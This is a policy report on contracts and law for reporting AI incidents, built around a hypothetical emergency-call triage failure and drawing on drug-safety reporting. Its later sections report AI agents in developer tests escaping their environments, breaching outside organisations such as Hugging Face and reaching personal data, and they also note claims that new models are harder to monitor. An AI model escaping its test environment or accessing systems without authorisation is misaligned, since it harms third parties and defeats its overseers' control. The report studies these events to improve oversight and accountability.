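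A model's tendency to underrate breathlessness might count as a warning sign of serious harm, though it is not a cyberattack or a loss of control. Even then, developers and governments would share the alert among themselves. The poison helpline would hear of the fault only if a contract required someone to tell it.

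## Regulator access: who files, and what an authority may inspect

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the emergency call could lead to three reports. The emergency service and the integrator would each have to inform the national authority, and the model provider might have to inform the AI Office. A contract can settle who prepares these reports and who supplies evidence when an authority asks questions.

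### Three ways to file

The parties could let the integrator file for everyone, since it will owe the main report as system provider. Alternatively, each party could file separately, or the emergency service, which is closest to the harm, could file first and the others could add what they know.

| Who files | Duplicates | Omissions | Conflicting accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator, for all | Few | If it misses the deadline or leaves something out, nobody else corrects it | Hidden, unless it must attach the others' objections |
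| Each party | Many, without a shared reference number | One report may fill a gap in another, but nobody checks the whole set | Visible, but the authority has to reconcile them |
| The emergency service, with supplements from the others | Few, if every supplement cites the first report | Technical details are missing until the supplements arrive | Visible as dated additions |

Filing through the integrator is the simplest option, but the integrator also has the most to lose, so it could play down its own prompt and emphasise the model update. Separate filing avoids that problem, but the reports may go to different offices. If the model provider reports a faulty version to the AI Office and the integrator reports a death to a national authority, the two offices may not realise that the reports concern the same event.

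A filing procedure needs to allow for corrections, because later information can greatly change the first account of an incident. The public statements about the Hugging Face breach, though not regulatory filings, are an example. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, as Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to *The Law of Stop*, the early account described a single system going astray, but reports in August described about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part in the attack.

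Splitting the reporting would suit the emergency call best. The emergency service will have to inform the authority anyway, so it can send a short first report. The integrator then files the full report, with a signed supplement from the model provider and any objections in the parties' own words. If the provider owes the AI Office a separate report, it cites the same reference number there.

### Duplicate reports and missed corrections

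Drug partners avoid duplicates mainly by agreeing which of them files. The international format for case reports also includes a worldwide case number that stays with a report when organisations pass it on. If two versions still reach EudraVigilance, EMA can link them under a single master case. EMA also searches the medical literature for some widely used substances and enters the cases itself, so that dozens of companies don't each report the same cases from a journal article.

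Authorities that share a case number may still have different information about the case. If a company corrects the case after sending it to several authorities, one that misses the correction will keep working from the old version.

Two authorities with different versions of a report could reasonably reach different conclusions. If the emergency service first reports an 11-minute wait and the call recording later shows seven minutes, an authority with only the first version will overestimate the delay. AI reports therefore need a version number as well as a case number, and the filer should keep a list of recipients and send them all every correction.

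### Why a contract cannot remove a legal duty

A filing clause can assign the task of reporting to another party, but, as with medicines, whoever the law requires to report remains responsible. The authority is not bound by the contract because it did not sign it. If the integrator promises to inform the authority on the emergency service's behalf and then forgets, the service has still broken the law. The service may have a claim against the integrator for breach of contract, but that is no defence against the authority.

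US drug distributors can meet their reporting duty by forwarding reports only because the regulation itself allows it. Article 26(5) of the AI Act does not give deployers that option.

The contract can reduce the risk of a missed report by requiring the filer to send the other parties a copy of its report and the authority's confirmation of receipt. A party that has its own duty to report and has not received this confirmation by an agreed time should file its own report, and no clause should require it to ask permission first.

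### Exceptions to confidentiality

Commercial contracts usually forbid each side from disclosing the other's confidential information unless the law requires it. That exception is too narrow for safety reporting because it may not cover a near miss, a voluntary warning or an answer to an informal question from an authority. Many clauses also require the disclosing party to notify the other side first so that it can object. If a report is due in ten days, a week spent arguing over whether a prompt is a trade secret could make it late.

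The exception should allow any party to give a competent authority information about a suspected incident, whether or not the law requires it. A party that files should tell the others at the same time, unless the authority forbids this. It can mark the trade secrets and ask the authority to protect them. The exception should also cover employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool, and a contract that discouraged staff from using it could conflict with EU whistleblower law.

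### What drug inspectors can demand

The EU's main directive on medicines allows national inspectors to examine the premises, records and documents of a licence holder and of any firm it employs for safety work. They can arrive without notice. An authority can also demand a copy of the master file at any time, and the licence holder must send it within seven days.

These powers let an inspector follow one case through several companies. In the example of the German licence holder and its Portuguese distributor, the inspector could start with the sales representative's note about the liver failure. The forwarding record would show when the distributor passed the report on, and the German company's database would show what happened next. If the note is dated three weeks before the database entry, the forwarding date would show which company caused the delay.

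Inspectors grade the failures they find as critical, major or minor, and the licence holder has to produce a plan to correct them, including those at a contractor. The licence holder therefore has a strong reason to insist on audit rights in its contracts, since it has to answer for records it does not hold.

### What EU authorities can demand from AI companies

The AI Act gives similar powers to two kinds of authority. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems that the models' own developers sell.

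Under Article 91 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission may require a model provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may begin with a less formal "structured dialogue".

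Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It may do so when the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. In the emergency call case, an expert could run the transcript on the old and new versions of the model instead of relying on the provider's test results.

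Before these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, access depended on the company. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the AI Office would use its enforcement powers to get access to Mythos "if needed".

Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A model provider can therefore give an authority details that it would refuse to give an integrator. The contract should let the provider send sensitive evidence directly to the authority and tell the integrator only that it has done so.

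Articles 91 and 92 apply to the model provider, which may hold very little evidence about a particular death. If zero retention was on, it has no copy of the fatal exchange. The emergency service has the recording and the integrator has the product log, and both fall under the national authority. For high-risk systems, that authority will be able to demand documentation and test data, make unannounced visits and, as a last resort, see the source code.

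If the fault lies in the model and the national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model by other means, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it under Article 75. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. A contract that obliges the model provider to answer questions about a serious incident within a few days would be faster.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

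The Commission's inquiry into the summer 2026 hacks by AI agents is the first real example of follow-up under these powers. It began informally. EU officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Around the same time, the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, and Fortune reports that the Commission may interview company employees during investigations.

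In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The AI Office then sent the two companies formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests to AI providers covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

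Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions questions about the incidents and the companies' response to them, and one about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter may be describing the October requests, which dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported by 9 October.

By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The research exemption would not help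 in the emergency call case, where the product was already in use.

The inquiry lasted far longer than any reporting deadline. More than four months after the incidents became public, the Commission had not decided whether to open proceedings. An integrator that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have logs of the incident to show an authority working at this pace. A model provider also needs information from its customers to answer some of the Commission's questions. For example, a provider that sells through resellers may not know which EU countries a fault affected unless integrators include the country in their incident reports.

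### Thinner powers in the United States

The same breach produced much less official follow-up in California. According to GovAI, state officials said it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois.

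Even when an incident is reportable, the state learns little about it. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a date and a short summary would leave unanswered, such as how strong the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. A state attorney general can investigate suspected violations of the law, but that is a poor substitute for a safety office that can ask technical questions about any serious incident.

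The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an official was still designing the process. Also in October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its ten practices include retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and checking containment before restarting an agent. They are voluntary, but a contract could make them binding between its parties.

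State authorities also differ in what they can pass on. California may send incident reports to the federal government, taking trade secrets and security into account. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, even though these assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security.

### Sharing between countries

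Suppose the model update that affected the emergency call also affects a poison helpline in Canada. The national authority in the EU could inform the Commission, but the Canadian authorities might not find out. Medicines have an established channel for sharing such information across borders. EMA passes reports of suspected reactions in the EU to the World Health Organization, whose global database lets reviewers compare cases from many countries.

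AI has only parts of a system for sharing reports across borders. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the US to benefit from European reports, but the agreements have to be negotiated first. The US and China are at an earlier stage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before a September summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement.

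The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed a broader system in a May 2026 report. Governments, international organisations and frontier AI companies could use a network of incident management bodies in different countries to jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of the report, says the report sets out six pillars and describes existing mechanisms as inadequate. In October The Future Society added that governments need the capacity to respond at home and dedicated channels for warning other countries. These are proposals, and no company has a duty to take part.

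An international channel also needs a rule for deciding which incidents to share. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. Harms that were individually minor but serious in total, such as mass-produced deepfakes, reached the threshold only when the researchers assessed related cases together. The researchers tested their own criteria, so other assessors might classify the incidents differently.

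Under these criteria, the emergency call might look like a local accident. A near miss at the Canadian helpline with the same model version would suggest a fault that affects more than one country. Authorities can connect the two only if both reports identify the version. The contract should therefore require the exact model version in every full report, and allow authorities to share the report with their foreign counterparts under equivalent confidentiality.

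### What the agreement should grant

The filer needs the right to obtain relevant logs from every party and pass them to the authority. The AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The Commission's inquiry has moved slowly, so the contract should require both parties to keep incident logs until the authority has finished or an agreed longer period has passed.

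An audit right has to cover every company that holds evidence. An AI contract could require the reseller and the model provider to consent to audits and inspections, as EU drug rules now require of subcontractors. A provider with thousands of customers cannot admit an auditor from each one. It could commission one independent audit a year and share the results, with a separate audit after a death or other serious harm. The parties should also promise to cooperate with authorities that have no direct power over them, such as those in another country.

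Every party should name a contact and a deputy, and keep contact details for the authorities it may have to inform. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), but an outside authority still needs the name and telephone number of someone to contact.

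The contract must also specify which parts of the system to preserve, because the law rarely does. *The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found none that fully specifies what companies must preserve when they stop a system. GovAI recommends that regulators specify the data developers must keep. For the emergency call, the model provider should keep the old version in a form that an authority's expert can query, without handing over the model's files. The provider should not delete that version until the authority agrees or confirms that it has no further questions.

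The agreement should state that a report admits no fault, although this binds only the companies that sign it, not a court, a prosecutor or the caller's family. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show exactly what failed and what the company's engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety investigator. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, which would give companies that report early and candidly some legal protection that a contract cannot provide.

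## Where the contract does not reach, and why parties may not report

A reporting agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and it works only if they notice problems and report them. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, AI agents running on the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test. An agreement between a model provider, an integrator and a deployer would not have covered the attack, because the models were not part of a product that anyone had bought or deployed.

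### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and had published a 23-page report by the end of the month. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement and promised more "in the coming weeks". It published a technical report on 26 August.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI had already "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing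 more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

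Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is disputed in California and the EU. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguably right, though far from clear. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the law's deception category could apply. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI may depend on whether they hid what they were doing. Any deception arguably happened outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

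OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required this notification. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

The Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

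A company that wanted to stay silent could therefore have found a legal argument for it in either jurisdiction. Even a clear duty to report might not have helped Hugging Face, because reports under these rules go to authorities, and the victim has no right to receive them.

### Victims with no contract

The dead caller's family is in a similar position to Hugging Face. The family has no contract with the integrator or the model provider and may not know that either exists.

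The companies can still promise each other to inform outsiders. If a party learns that the product has harmed someone, the agreement could require it to tell that person or organisation within a few days, unless an authority asks it to wait. Many legal systems also let a contract give outsiders a right they can enforce themselves, so the family could demand the notice.

Late notice can make the harm worse, because victims who don't know about a breach can't protect themselves. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. California says some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

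Victims also need somewhere to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents has no structured route for reports from users, researchers or other third parties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product, in which 81% reported the problem to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. By analogy, the caller's family would probably complain to the emergency service, which should pass the complaint on as an incident report.

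Outsiders can also sue. On 29 September LASST, a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the case relies partly on a state law in force since January. Under that law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the LASST reading is correct, the same law would stop an integrator or deployer in California from blaming the model's autonomy, but it would not require developers, integrators or deployers to tell the victim what happened.

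### Incidents during a developer's own testing

Anthropic had a similar incident that summer. One of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Fischer and Presta note that Anthropic has published a comprehensive report on its own breakouts.

A 24-hour reporting deadline would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face, because the 24 hours begin only when someone notices the event. Developers also need a duty to look for incidents, such as a daily check for any contact between a test model and outside systems.

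Incidents of this kind could become more serious. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. A supply agreement could require the developer to tell customers whenever it loses control of a model it sells them, or of a closely related one. A customer running its own agents on the model has an obvious interest in knowing.

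Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because customers cannot see inside the developer's test environment. Even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to get the information. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

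Contracts can do more when a developer hires an outside lab to run the tests. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during such a test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public about it nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The testing contract could have required the lab and Google to alert each other within hours and to agree in advance who would warn the victims.

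### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. The licence is usually the only contract between the user and the developer, and it could require users to report serious harm. But the developer doesn't know who the users are, so it cannot remind them to report, check their records or warn them of a fault. It also cannot withdraw copies they have already downloaded.

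Some evidence is easier to preserve with an open model. If the integrator in the emergency call case had run one on its own servers, it would have the model files as well as the product log. It could repeat the fatal call on the same version at any time, because no provider could retire that version during the investigation.

Nobody would pool the reports. Fifty integrators could each find that the model underrates breathlessness and treat it as a problem with their own prompt. The emergency service's contract could require the integrator to send confirmed faults to the developer's public channel and to check the model's download page for warnings before each release. Hosting platforms could show known faults on that page and notify accounts that had downloaded the model. These notifications would not reach people who got copies outside the platform, and a small volunteer developer may have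 no one to read the reports.

### Near misses

Contracts can require reports of near misses, which most of the reporting laws don't cover. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events.

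If AI failures follow a similar pattern, most of the evidence about a faulty model will come from events that hurt nobody. A call-taker who corrects a low ranking in two seconds has little reason to fill in a form, and no patient or relative will complain.

The ratio could help the parties notice when reports are missing. An emergency service that records three deaths and two near misses in a year has probably failed to record most of its near misses. The hospital figures may not transfer to AI, so the parties should work out the usual ratio for their own product before drawing conclusions.

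### Harm between several companies' agents

Suppose an emergency service uses an AI agent that sends ambulances to the hospital showing the most free beds. A hospital uses another company's agent, which lowers its displayed bed count as soon as ambulances set off towards it. The first agent then redirects the ambulances halfway, and a patient dies on the road. Each agent followed its instructions, and the two suppliers have no contract with each other.

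Such interactions can be very fast. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. They also report that the insurers Great American, AIG and W.R. Berkley want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks from coverage. If they do, the insurers will have less reason to ask their customers about such incidents.

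The emergency service and the hospital could close part of this gap because they know they work together. They could agree on a joint incident contact and require their suppliers to log every message between the agents, with an identifier for each agent and the company that runs it. This would not work for agents that meet on the open internet, where neither side can know in advance whom it will deal with.

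### Why a company may stay silent

Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from disclosure in court. Some companies respond to the same fear by keeping fewer records, which leaves them with less to report.

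Voluntary disclosure can also draw scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more of it than less cooperative ones. In its complaint, California draws on OpenAI's own statements about the breach and calls them "self-serving". The state would have had fewer statements to quote from a rival that had hidden a similar incident.

The contract can also make parties more afraid to report. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide, recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. For example, the supplier would not be liable if the customer had skipped an agreed human review. This is a sensible way to divide the cost of a fault, but a party can lose out by reporting honestly. If the emergency service reports that its call-taker trusted the ranking without checking it, the service may lose its claim against the integrator.

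A company may also fear that reporting will lose it business. If an integrator's report reveals a breach of the provider's usage policy, the integrator risks suspension and could lose its whole product. The provider worries that customers might switch to a competitor after a warning.

Reporting also takes staff time, while much of the benefit goes to others. An integrator that has already worked around a model fault in its own prompt might spend 40 hours documenting the fault, mainly to protect the provider's other customers. A small company could decide that it can't spare the time.

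Parties often fail to report an incident because they never noticed it, rather than to hide it. OpenAI is among the best-resourced AI companies, yet by its own account it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. A call-taker on a busy shift is much less likely to recognise that software ranked a caller too low.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Drug safety researchers have measured this problem for decades. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

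Many of these studies covered doctors who had no legal duty to report, so the review alone cannot show that duties fail. Sweden is a better test because it required doctors to report serious reactions. In *Under-reporting of serious adverse drug reactions in Sweden*, Bäckström and colleagues (2004) searched hospital records for reactions that doctors should have reported and found that 86% were missing from the official register.

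A more recent review, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon et al., 2023), found that studies most often linked underreporting to the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, and to procrastination or lack of interest. Both are easier to fix than fear of a lawsuit.

Other reporting systems do much better. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A bird strike is also much easier to recognise than a drug reaction, because a sick patient's symptoms could have many causes. A low ranking on an emergency call is closer to a drug reaction in this respect.

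Most drug safety reports are probably lost at the first step, when a busy doctor has to suspect the drug and write to someone. A contract between companies does not bind that doctor, and an AI agreement would have the same weakness if it bound the emergency service but changed nothing for its call-takers. The service could add a one-press "ranking looks wrong" button to call-takers' screens, attach the call details automatically and tell staff what happened to each report.

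### Contractual remedies, and how they could backfire

An audit can estimate how many faults go unreported. Suppose call-takers report 40 faulty rankings in a quarter. An auditor who has not seen their reports checks a random sample of recorded calls and finds 60 faulty rankings, 12 of which the call-takers had reported. That is a reporting rate of 20%, which suggests about 200 faulty rankings in total (40 ÷ 0.2). The true number could be higher, since the auditor may also miss faults that are hard to spot.

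If a poor audit result leads straight to a penalty, companies have a reason to keep fewer records. The contract should therefore list the records each party must keep and treat a missing log as more serious than a low reporting rate. A first poor result could lead to training and a second audit rather than a penalty.

Targets for the number of reports are risky. An integrator that earns a bonus for a low incident count will discourage reports, and one that has to file at least ten a month will send trivial ones. Measures that are harder to manipulate are safer, such as the time from first suspicion to first notice, and the share of serious incidents that a party heard about from an outsider before its own staff noticed. OpenAI would have scored badly on the second measure after the Hugging Face breach.

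The provider can also promise in the contract not to suspend a customer because of what it reports in good faith. The provider could still restrict a dangerous function, such as automatic reordering of the queue, but would leave the rest of the service running while the integrator fixed the function. The protection should exclude deliberate violations, because otherwise a customer that had knowingly broken the rules could avoid suspension by reporting just before the provider caught it. It should also exclude reports made after the provider had asked about the incident.

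**Indemnities.** A model provider could promise to cover an integrator's losses from model faults if the integrator reports them on time. This would reward reporting, but a strict deadline could discourage it. If the deadline is 24 hours and the integrator discovers on day three that an employee overlooked a complaint, reporting it would bring no cover and would create evidence against the integrator. A better clause reduces the cover only by the extra loss the delay caused.

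An indemnity also gives the integrator a reason to blame the model and the provider a reason to deny that the model was at fault, so an independent expert should decide any claim for money.

Termination is the remedy most likely to backfire. If a provider ends the contract over one late report, it loses its source of information about the fault, and its other customers learn not to report. The emergency service might also lose its assistant overnight, with no staff to replace it. The parties should reserve termination for deliberate concealment or repeated failures, and allow a transition period for any service that people's lives depend on.

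*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, describes a milder financial incentive. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In a supply contract, the integrator could get part of its deposit back after each satisfactory audit. A large deposit would exclude small companies, so the amount should depend on the value of the contract.

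### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identified seven design choices. The last column applies each choice to the agreement in the emergency call case.

| Design choice | Options | Possible choice for the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning, with money claims handled separately |
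| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Reports from anyone, received by the integrator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, with a separate route for security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for companies, voluntary for the public |
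| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies named, individual staff confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing between the parties, and an audit after serious harm |

The choice of goal for a reporting system affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim say that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an organisation that may fine them.

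The US Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses the fear of punishment by separating the collection of reports from enforcement. The aviation regulator funds the system, but reports go to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes names, and the regulator generally may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. US railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

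An AI agreement could copy the separation by sending reports to an independent body or, more cheaply, to safety staff who are barred from passing them to the legal or sales teams. The railway example suggests that, if companies are to report, they need to trust the recipient and see that reports lead to repairs.

The parties can also agree not to use incident reports in claims against each other. Only a safe harbour in law could stop a regulator or the caller's family from using them. Such a law should protect the report but not the underlying evidence, so that the family could still obtain the call recording and the ranking even if the company had attached them to a report.

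### Law or contract

The first argument for a law is that some companies would never sign a contract that requires them to report incidents. A model provider that demands incident reports may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a statute binds both. A law can also protect people outside the contract, cover a developer's internal tests and give investigators the power to demand records.

Legal reporting duties have had measurable effects in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints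 about data breaches.

GovAI makes seven recommendations for improving the law. Companies could adopt parts of most of them by contract without waiting for legislators.

| GovAI's recommendation | What a contract could do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Require near-miss reports between the parties | Reports from companies outside the agreement |
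| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Require the developer to tell its customers | A way for customers to check |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Name an investigator in advance | Power to question outsiders |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Require identifiers and logs | Coverage of unknown agents |
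| Specify the data that developers must preserve | List the records and how long to keep them | Penalties beyond the contract |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Limit claims between the parties | Protection from regulators and victims |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Set deadlines and retest the product | A duty to inform the whole industry |

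One reply in favour of contracts is that they can take effect sooner than statutory duties. The AI Act's duties for emergency call systems will not apply until December 2027, and the guidance on serious incidents still seems to be a draft. An emergency service that renews its contract in January could have a reporting clause the same month. A contract can also include details that no legislator would know, such as the on-duty engineer's telephone number, the model version to preserve and the button on the call-taker's screen.

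Laws can also be slow and fragmented in practice. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that the EU AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines, and that it cannot keep a model off the European market.

Speed is an advantage only if companies sign, and so far they have shown little interest in contracts of this kind. Their main existing agreement, between members of the Frontier Model Forum, covers a narrow set of security and public safety risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

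Public buyers are in the best position to start, because they can make a reporting clause a condition of purchase and lose little by doing so. Legislators could then see which definitions and deadlines worked before imposing them on everyone else. They should require reporting on developers' internal tests and on harm to people outside the contract without waiting for those results, because no customer has both the information and the bargaining power to deal with these issues.
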